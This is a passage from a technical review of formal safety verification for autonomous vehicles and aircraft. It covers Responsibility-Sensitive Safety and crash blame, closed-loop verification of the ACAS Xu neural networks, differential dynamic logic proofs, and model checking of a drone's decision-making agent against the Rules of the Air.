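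The derivation of the formula proves that this response works once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to a whole journey by induction. A car that sets off with a safe gap cannot hit the car in front while the gap stays safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car begins the proper response, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the argument repeats from there. The car can therefore avoid hitting the car in front throughout the journey by checking the current gap and responding properly whenever it is unsafe.

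RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car has caught up with another in its lane, it must brake. If two cars are side by side and drifting together, they must stop moving sideways. These definitions also give an exact meaning to "cut in", which Rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code tells overtaking drivers not to do. A car cuts in recklessly if it moves across when the gap along the road is less than the safe distance.

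The car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring car separately, then obey the strictest one. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If one did, a car might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. Drivers in front have few duties to those behind them partly because more duties would have invalidated the proof.

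If all road users follow the rules, no collisions can happen. A single car that follows them is guaranteed not to hit the car in front as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses.

Proving that real driving software follows the rules is much harder, because a lot of it is machine-learned. A common solution is to leave that software as it is and add a simple controller, which carries out the proper response, and a monitor, which decides whether the software or the controller drives. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, proved properties of such a design for a car pulling over to stop at a chosen spot. While working on the proof, they found that the monitor must switch to the simple controller as soon as two more control cycles of full acceleration could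 break the condition.

Each rule covers one kind of situation, such as following, merging or crossing, and needs its own proof. Hasuo expects that developing a comprehensive set of rules will take enormous effort. In situations without a proven rule, the monitor provides no guarantee and the car relies on the original software.

### Who is responsible for a crash

In RSS, road users are responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. When two vehicles that can see each other collide, at least one must be responsible, because the theorem shows that they cannot collide if both make the proper response.

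The choice of parameters can determine which car is to blame. Suppose a car moves into a lane 80 m ahead of another, both at 30 m/s, then brakes at 8 m/s², and the other car hits it. If the parameters give a safe distance of 103 m, the merging car cut in recklessly, though the rear car shares responsibility if it could have avoided the crash. If they give 60 m, the merge was proper and only the rear car is at fault.

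Under this definition, a driver can also be at fault for driving sensibly. Suppose the rear car follows at exactly 60 m, and the front driver sees a child in the road and brakes at 10 m/s², above the assumed limit of 8 m/s². The front car stops in 45 m instead of 56 m, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h. If the rear car had no room to swerve, it did all that RSS requires, and the front driver is responsible because they braked harder than the limit.

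Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unclear in the following case. A car is following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. RSS allowed the follower to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules, but it was not in the crash.

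These results are odd because RSS was meant to define causing a crash but instead defines breaking a rule. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object that RSS does not explicitly consider causation. They propose measuring how far one road user's action reduces another's collision-free options, compared with the first user's normal action. If a pedestrian would have had 100 equally sized sets of safe movements, and a robot cutting across leaves only 40, the robot scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the robot left the pedestrian no way to avoid a collision.

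This measure comes in degrees, so it captures something that RSS misses. But someone still has to define what the robot would "normally" do, and a robot that does exactly that scores zero by definition. George and colleagues suggest that RSS could supply that norm, but then the disputes about its parameters would return.

Blaming whoever could have prevented a crash can give the opposite result to RSS. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a 2025 paper on counterfactual responsibility, describes a man who braked for a yellow light before a lorry hit him from behind. In the paper's model, the vehicles collide whenever he brakes, whatever the lorry driver does. He is responsible under this test because only he could have prevented the crash. Under RSS, the lorry driver would be to blame for following too closely to stop.

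In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of definition matters. They trained a simulated car to provoke crashes with self-driving software, then replayed each crash with a reference driver in place of the software. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they attributed the crash to the software. They used three reference drivers: one from the UN lane-keeping regulation, one from Japan's car industry and one based on RSS.

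| Reference driver | Crashes attributed to the software |
|---|---|
| UN regulation | 88.7% |
| Japanese industry | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three agree | 73.8% |

Only 2.2% of the crashes were unavoidable for all three, so whether the software was at fault in the remaining 24% depended on the reference driver. RSS did not always give the highest share of software-caused crashes. On crashes from a different generator, the software was at fault in 15% under RSS, compared with 36.4% under the Japanese model. All three reference drivers can brake but not steer, so they are less informative about roundabouts. The percentages are also weak evidence about ordinary crashes, since Xiao and colleagues designed their generator to produce avoidable ones. But they are good evidence that "the software was at fault" has no settled meaning unless the reference driver is specified.

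### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other. The effect is large. For two cars at 30 m/s, with the rear car accelerating at 2 m/s² during its response time, the formula gives:

| Response time | Rear car's minimum braking | Front car's maximum braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
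| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 159 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 71 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 31 m |

If the rear car can't assume a limit on how hard the front car brakes, it must treat every car ahead as stationary. German rules let a self-driving car assume a limit of 10 m/s². In 2022, the only assumptions IEEE knew of in regulation were this one and the UN's 5 m/s² threshold.

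IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It lists the assumptions a safety model must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A model of one car following another must include a maximum for the front car's braking, but IEEE's overview gives no number for this maximum, only a symbol. Two developers could therefore both consider the required assumption, choose different values for it, and calculate safe distances of 60 m and 71 m.

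A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values. IEEE (2026) reports that it came out in April 2025 and that a May 2026 amendment extended the main standard to more situations and kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. The choice that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make thus seems to remain largely with developers.

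### When the assumptions fail

If another driver breaks the rules, the fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve out of danger if it can do so without endangering anyone else. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety, since the car may have no safe way to avoid a crash. Proofs about car controllers often exclude such cases. For example, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) rules out starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable.

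*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut et al., 2023) went further by proving what a car can still guarantee when one assumption fails but weaker ones hold. In the paper's example, a car tries to pull over at a chosen spot, and one rule guarantees that it will arrive safely if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If they don't, the car switches to the ordinary RSS rule, which still prevents collisions but does not guarantee that it reaches the spot. The RSS rule also relies on assumptions, such as a limit on how hard the car in front brakes.

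The car may also perform worse than the safe-distance calculation assumes. If a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s², a gap of 60 m is about 43 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different parameters for rain and ice, but the car then has to determine how slippery the road is.

A self-driving car also has to know where the other cars are. If its sensors miss the car ahead, RSS cannot guarantee that it will avoid hitting that car, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. In the example, even overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s makes the calculated safe distance about 8 m too short.

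Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that engineers can test sensing on recorded data, and that a car should have at least two independent systems for detecting any object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of driving data would then be enough, instead of a billion. This estimate depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy rain might well affect both. IEEE's working-group page lists errors of perception and prediction as outside the scope of IEEE 2846.

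### Caution in traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves say that drivers travelling at 30 m/s commonly keep much less than 45 m from the car in front. A self-driving car that kept 103 m, or even 60 m, would leave room for other cars to move in ahead of it. It would then have to drop back to restore the gap, and in dense traffic it might do this repeatedly.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult driving tests, treats the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. This suits a safety guarantee but makes them a poor guide to which crashes are physically avoidable. *ScenePilot* therefore uses a version of RSS in which cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. In that version, the minimum distance between two cars with the same speed and brakes is zero.

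Defenders of RSS reply that computers can react faster than people and brake more effectively. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 6 m/s², the safe distance is only 31 m. This answer is reasonable if the car can react that quickly and its passengers accept hard braking in an emergency. Hasuo also suggests rules that allow swerving as well as braking, which would permit smaller gaps, and assumptions that vary by country and type of road.

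The response time can also vary. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers a car that saves computing power by letting a remote server plan its path. Sending data back and forth takes time, so the car needs a larger gap while the server is planning. The paper's system repeatedly checks the RSS condition with the longer response time. If the condition fails, the system checks it again with the time the car would need to switch back to its own computer and respond.

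If the second check succeeds, the situation is "guarded", which means the server may continue but the car prepares to take over. If both fail, the car switches back and makes the proper response. Suppose responding takes 1 s through the server and 0.5 s on board, including the switch. With the rear car braking at 6 m/s² and the other values as before, the situation is guarded at gaps between about 39 m and 60 m. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where it improved safety over existing ways of deciding when to use a server, and ran it on a test car. They acknowledge that the method reduces how often the car can use the server.

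## ACAS Xu: verified networks in an unsafe collision-avoidance system

A monitor can guard a self-driving car without anyone verifying the learned software that normally drives it, but researchers have also tried to verify learned software directly. One of their most popular test cases is a set of 45 small neural networks that advise a drone which way to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. The networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the planned successor to TCAS II. The fielded product does not use them, so the collisions described below involve only the prototype. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic that regulators accepted for ACAS X as a lookup table, and the compression of that table into neural networks as research.

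TCAS II follows hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers computed a table that gives the average penalty for each manoeuvre in each situation, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. To compute the table, they assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert, treated the intruder's accelerations and the pilot's delay as random, and worked backwards in time from the collision. This gives the best advice on average if the assumptions are right, but it does not guarantee that no collision will happen.

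Even a cut-down table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, and the 45 networks together need less than 3 MB. There is one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs:

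| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to the drone's heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the drone and the intruder |

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

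### Ten properties of single outputs

Each unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, could easily analyse weighted sums alone. But each ReLU unit creates two cases, positive and negative, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

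Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex algorithm to avoid most of these cases. To check a property, their program searches for an input that breaks it, and if it can show that no such input exists, the property is proved. The program lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and then repairs them, splitting a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

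They checked ten properties. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

(1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800) AND (−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06) AND (ψ ≥ 3.10) AND (v_own ≥ 980) AND (v_int ≥ 960) → the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

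| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | True of 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | True of 1 network, false of 35 |
| 3 | No "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead and approaching | True of all 42 networks tested |
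| 4 | No "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone | True of all 42 networks tested |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | Particular advice in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | True of the one network tested for each |
| 7 | No strong turns when vertical separation is large | No answer |
| 8 | When vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False of the one network tested |

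The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network and the table gave different advice. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the specification was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The team considered this acceptable.

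Researchers still use property 2 as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests methods for estimating how likely the networks are to violate it. But the paper describes the property as forbidding the networks from ranking "clear of conflict" as the best option, whereas the 2017 definition forbids ranking it as the worst. When an intruder is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" is presumably the right advice, so the 2026 wording would count correct answers as unsafe.

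### From advice to collisions

All ten properties are "open-loop", meaning that they concern what a network outputs for a given input and not what the aircraft does next. A network could therefore satisfy property 3 and still fly the drone into the intruder, if it advised "clear of conflict" until the aircraft were 1,800 ft apart. At the speeds property 3 covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they would then be less than a second from colliding. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 ft sideways. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

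Answering that requires a closed-loop analysis. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, which changes the network's inputs a second later and perhaps its advice. The system's task is process control, which means keeping a physical process within set limits by sensing, choosing and acting. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, define each part of the loop:

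| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Controller | The networks, which give new advice once a second |
| Aircraft motion | Both aircraft keep a constant speed; the intruder flies straight and the drone turns exactly as advised |
| Initial states | The aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range |
| Unsafe states | The aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally, with no time left until they lose vertical separation |

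A path is a sequence of states one second apart, each following from the previous one according to the advice given and the motion of the aircraft. The system is safe if no path leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. Bak and Tran wanted to prove the system safe for every drone speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s, the ranges for which the networks had been trained.

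They also assumed perfect sensors and no delay in following advice. A real system would have to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn, so a proof under these assumptions would establish fairly little. A counterexample would be more informative, because bad data or a slow pilot could not have caused it.

### Working backwards

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system can get into. Most tools work forwards from the initial states. Calculating a neural network's exact outputs for a large set of inputs takes a lot of computation, so these tools often use a larger set that contains all of those outputs and is easier to handle. If the larger set contains no collision, the system is safe, but if it does contain one, the collision may be an artefact of the approximation.

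Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from the collisions. They first rounded the states passed to the networks, initially in steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The rounded, or "quantised", system has a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each relevant one without analysing their internal workings.

They then divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 partitions. This is the product of 4 regions for the drone's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the drone's heading, 5 options for the previous advice, and 2 for whether the aircraft stay at the same altitude.

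For each partition, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on those states, keeps the states where the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and repeats the process from there. If it runs out of states, no path leads to that partition. If it reaches a state more than 60,760 ft out, it has found a collision path for the quantised system. It then replays the path on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, the program makes the rounding finer and tries again.

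Bak and Tran usually found a collision involving the original networks within a minute. In one, the drone is flying at 114 ft/s and the intruder is coming from behind at 1,100 ft/s at the same altitude. The drone is moving away from the intruder's path, and if both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 ft apart, far enough to remain well clear even under the 2017 definition for drones. But when they are about 54,500 ft apart, the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for most of the next minute. The drone turns nearly 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the last recorded distance between them is 254 ft.

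This intruder may be unrealistic, since its speed of about 650 knots exceeds the 600 knots that Christensen and colleagues give as the maximum ground speed in the ACAS X standards. But Bak and Tran also found a collision between an intruder flying at 390 ft/s, or about 230 knots, and a drone flying at 111 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean "directly behind", so a small movement of the aircraft caused a large jump in the network's input. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing such angles with their sines and cosines, which do not jump.

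Since many of the collisions involved slow drones, Bak and Tran next considered a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding, they proved the quantised system safe at these speeds by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. This result has little practical value on its own because the speeds, about 590 to 710 knots, are almost entirely above the limit in the standards, and the proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s could enter and leave the 500 ft zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to continuous time.

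The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Bak and Tran found a counterexample on the original networks with a drone flying at 964 ft/s and the aircraft at different altitudes. When the aircraft lost vertical separation, they were 498.5 ft apart, 1.5 ft less than the property requires.

### What random simulations missed

Bak and Tran also tested how easily random simulation would have found these failures. They chose starting directions and speeds at random from the full operating range and ran 1.5 million encounters, as many as the networks' developers had used in an earlier evaluation. They repeated this 100 times for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 times for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking.

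| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in any unsafe path found by simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe path reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At a rate of 0.07 unsafe paths per batch, about 93% of batches with changing altitude would contain none. Even with aircraft at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in any unsafe path that simulation found flew at 928 ft/s, so 150 million simulations did not produce the kind of collision that happened at 390 ft/s.

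Engineers nevertheless normally judge collision-avoidance systems by simulation. They draw encounters from statistical models of real air traffic and calculate the near-collision risk ratio, the measure that Chen and colleagues used for drones. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that, by this kind of measure, TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do and their crews follow the advice. Developers also test the systems in flight. They flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version that will replace TCAS II on airliners, and then evaluated it for nine months in normal operations.

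A system can have an excellent risk ratio and still steer a drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it, because the ratio is an average that does not separate the collisions a system fails to prevent from those it causes. But "no collisions ever" is too strict a requirement in general, because no advice can save a slow drone from a fast aircraft that is trying to hit it. Bak and Tran's requirement is more reasonable because their intruder flies straight, but one of their counterexamples may only show that 10 nautical miles is too short a range. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, and the drone was too slow to get away.

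### Proofs with no time limit

Forward closed-loop tools usually cover a fixed, often short period, although a car should be safe on a trip of any length. One benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on making such tools faster, runs for 50 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 10 seconds.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can express and prove properties with no time limit. It describes a system as a program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations, which describe continuous motion. The formula [program] q means that q is true after every possible run of the program. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates this with a simple car at position p that must never reach position 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The property to prove is:

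(T > 0 AND p > 0) → [(controller; motion)*] p > 0

The semicolon means "followed by" and the asterisk means "repeated any number of times". For the property to hold, the controller must choose only velocities for which p + Tv > 0. If the car is 10 m from position 0 and T is 2 seconds, it may move backwards at any speed below 5 m/s. p is then still positive when the controller next acts, so the same argument applies to every later round. A condition that stays true after every round is called an invariant, and the RSS proof for a whole journey uses the same kind of induction.

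The proof covers any controller that obeys the rule. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this to verify neural networks. It proves a general rule safe in dL, then checks that the network obeys the rule in every state that satisfies the invariant. For the simple car, this would mean checking that the network's choice of v satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every positive p. This is an open-loop check, like those in *Reluplex*, but it does rule out collisions, because the rule's safety proof accounts for the car's motion.

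Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that produce climb or descend advice for drones or aircraft, a vertical counterpart to the 45 networks of ACAS Xu. They considered intruders in level flight and took their rule from an earlier dL proof about collision avoidance. They proved that the networks' next advice was safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The networks were unsafe for the other six kinds of previous advice, each of which had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one example, the advice is first to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and then to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

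The two safe results have gaps. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advice, so they would have missed a network that wrongly gave it. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

### The highway car and its simulator

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Teuber, Platzer and Enguerrand Prebet then applied the method to a case study from the ABZ 2025 conference. The case study consisted of a written specification, a driving simulator and neural networks trained in that simulator. Using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, they proved that a rule for staying behind or ahead of another car in the same lane prevents collisions. Like RSS, the rule for following compares where the two cars would stop.

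They could not apply the rule to the networks supplied with the case study, because "brake" meant different things in the specification and the simulator. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" reduced a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated.

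The team therefore trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly. Their verification tool found 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Starting from a sample state in each region, the simulator produced 538 crashes when the car in front drove normally and 3,593 when it braked hard. In a separate test with 1,000 starting states from which a crash was avoidable, the car controlled by the network crashed in 996 runs behind a braking car. It never crashed with either a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking or a "shield" that restricted the network to its highest-ranked safe action.

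Cars in the simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The team trained another network with frequent emergency braking, and it never crashed in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. But verification found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations starting from them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

In 40 of these cases, and in 181 with normal traffic, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof had shown to be impossible. The simulator calculates motion in short steps. When the team shortened the steps, the crashes despite emergency stops disappeared, but the crash caused by the network remained in almost all of the cases. The researchers generally assumed that their model was right and the simulator wrong, but they acknowledge that this will not always be true.

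More recently, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies dL to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. It combines a proof about a model of the vehicle controller with checks on the software as it runs. The proof covers safety and "liveness", here meaning that some way of controlling the vehicle brings it to its target. This excludes a controller that is safe only because it never lets the vehicle move. The researchers had to redo older proofs from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer support some of the commands in them.

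### The table as specification

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid the question of collisions by treating the lookup table itself as the specification. Their "Safety Net" pairs a neural network with a small table of all the inputs for which the network gives the wrong advice. The system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

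They built Safety Nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The original tables cover a finite grid of situations, so the researchers could run the networks on every grid point, including more than 4 million for each of the nine vertical networks. In the best designs, the networks matched the original tables at 97% or more of the points. The complete system matches them at every point, and the horizontal version takes up almost a thousandth of the space of the original table.

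This is a strong guarantee about compression, but real aircraft are usually between the grid points, where Christensen and colleagues have not proved agreement. The tables for the full ACAS X standards are up to 10,000 times larger than those they used. And if the original table advises a turn into another aircraft's path, the Safety Net will too. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether the table has the same faults. But Teuber and colleagues note that an earlier dL analysis had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, before anyone compressed it into neural networks.

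## Checking the decisions of a software pilot

When one of the ACAS Xu networks advises a right turn, an engineer can see that this option had the lowest score, but not why. Researchers at the University of Liverpool tried to avoid this problem by putting an aircraft's decisions in a separate program that people can read. They then proved properties of the decisions, not of where the aircraft ends up.

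In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) also define autonomy in terms of decisions, describing autonomous systems as those that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher call a system automatic if it follows a script, and adaptive if it continually adjusts to its surroundings, like a walking robot that takes shorter steps on ice. They would call the robot autonomous only if it could also leave its path to examine something interesting.

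Dennis and Fisher admit that this distinction is hard to make without looking at how a system is built, and other researchers have proposed a causal test instead. This is hardly a problem for the Liverpool design, because a known part of the software makes the high-level choices.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

In this design, an autopilot handles continuous control, such as holding a heading. The decision-making program, called the agent, acts only when there is a choice to make, such as after a fault or when another aircraft approaches. The agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. Other software compares the readings with thresholds and passes on the result, so the agent faces few enough situations for a computer to check them all.

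The agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. These are technical terms. For example, "the agent believes p" means that p is on a list the program keeps, so anyone can look up the agent's beliefs, though some may be false.

Engineers write the agent's plans in advance in a programming language called Gwendolen. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new belief or goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals) and a list of steps. In each cycle, the agent adds beliefs from its sensors, processes its messages, selects an intention and a plan whose guard is true, and carries out steps from the plan.

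In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, described an agent with 44 plans that takes a drone from the ramp through take-off to landing. Suppose the drone is flying normally when another aircraft approaches head-on:

1. The belief "normal flight" triggers a plan that asks the sensor unit for a report.
2. The sensor unit reports an approaching object. This triggers a plan that asks the navigation software for a report.
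3. The navigation software replies that the drone should change heading. The agent now has both reports and adopts the goal of making a decision.
4. The plan for this pair of reports has the guard "normal flight", which is true. Its only step is to adopt the goal of dealing with the object, so the agent sets the heading change aside.
5. The plan for dealing with the object deletes the belief "normal flight", changes the direction to "right", adds the belief "object approaching" and asks for new reports.

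Steps 4 and 5 show why the drone turned right and why it did not make the heading change that the navigation software requested.

### Exploring every run

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system. Webster and colleagues first used SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, on a simplified drone controller that had ordinary variables instead of beliefs. They then checked the Gwendolen agent with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which extends NASA's model checker for Java programs.

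AJPF executes the agent program itself. When the agent could receive either of two reports, AJPF follows the run with one, then goes back and follows the run with the other. It checks the property along each run. If the property fails on a run, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of rounds. If the sensor unit can give two reports and the navigation software three, there are six combinations per round and about 60 million possible sequences over ten rounds. Model checkers of this kind avoid repeated work by storing the states they have already reached. If two runs reach the same state, the same things can happen next in both, so the checker needs to continue only one of them.

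This method does not need a realistic model of air traffic. The simulated sensor unit raises alerts arbitrarily, including in sequences that would never happen in real flight, so any property that holds for all sequences also holds for the real ones. The ACAS Xu analysis, by contrast, had to assume that the intruder flies straight. But the Liverpool model contains no positions or speeds, so it cannot show whether two aircraft collide.

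### Three Rules of the Air

Webster and colleagues chose three rules from Britain's Rules of the Air, which were about 15,000 words long. They left out rules about specific heights and distances, which their model did not represent, and rules that depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intentions. In the properties below, B means "the agent believes".

| Rule | Property |
|---|---|
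| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | always (B object approaching → B direction right) |
| Near an airfield, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | always (B changing heading AND B near airfield AND NOT B told otherwise → NOT B direction right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | always (B taxiing → B taxi clearance given) |

"Told otherwise" covers controllers' instructions, ground signals and the pattern of other traffic. The team did not model these separately. They chose the rules on head-on encounters and airfield turns partly because the two can conflict.

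The simple controller and the Gwendolen agent both satisfied all three rules. SPIN checked each rule in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes or hours.

To see whether AJPF would catch a typical programming mistake, the team changed the plan in step 4 so that the agent adopted both the goal of dealing with the object and the goal of changing heading. The drone then began turning right to avoid the other aircraft but turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on property.

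However, this property is weaker than the rule. In Webster and colleagues' published plans, the same plan adds the belief "object approaching" and sets the direction to "right". An agent that ignored every report from its sensor unit would never acquire this belief, so it would satisfy the property without ever avoiding anything. Similarly, the warehouse cart satisfied its stopping property if nobody pressed the button. A better property would start from the report: always (B sensor unit reports object → eventually B direction right).

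Sometimes a good pilot should break the head-on rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a drone that turned right would fly into its path. Webster and colleagues therefore added plans that make the drone turn left in this case. The new agent violated the original property, so they replaced it with three, for a right turn, a left turn and an unknown intention. The one for a right turn is:

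always (B object approaching AND B other aircraft intends right → B direction right)

The agent satisfied all three. Webster and colleagues argue that their exception does not really conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots are expected to interpret the rules with "airmanship", or good judgement. They may well be right, but they chose the exception themselves, and a regulator would have to agree with it before the proof could count as evidence of compliance.

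### From outcomes to choices

Bak and Tran tried to prove that aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks never collide. Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead want to prove that an agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous. In their notation, where I means "the agent intends" and φ is any goal, this is:

B(φ → eventually bad) → NOT I(φ)

If the agent believes that achieving φ will lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. An agent that satisfies this formula may still cause a collision, but not by pursuing a goal that it believed would lead to one.

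One argument for this weaker requirement is that nobody has a perfect model of the world or can guarantee outcomes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, because a broken fuel line might push it off. But they could prove that if the satellite's agent believes it is off the path, it will form an intention to return. Attempting such proofs also helped find bugs. In one failed proof, the agent received a request to move elsewhere while recovering from a fault, and tried to move the satellite to two places at once.

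They also argue that people judge each other this way. We consider a pilot safe if they consider the available information and competently make the safest choice they can see. Safety arguments for aircraft usually just assume that a human pilot will do this, but engineers can check whether a software agent does. After an accident, it is also possible to check whether the agent's beliefs included the danger, which matters to investigators and the public.

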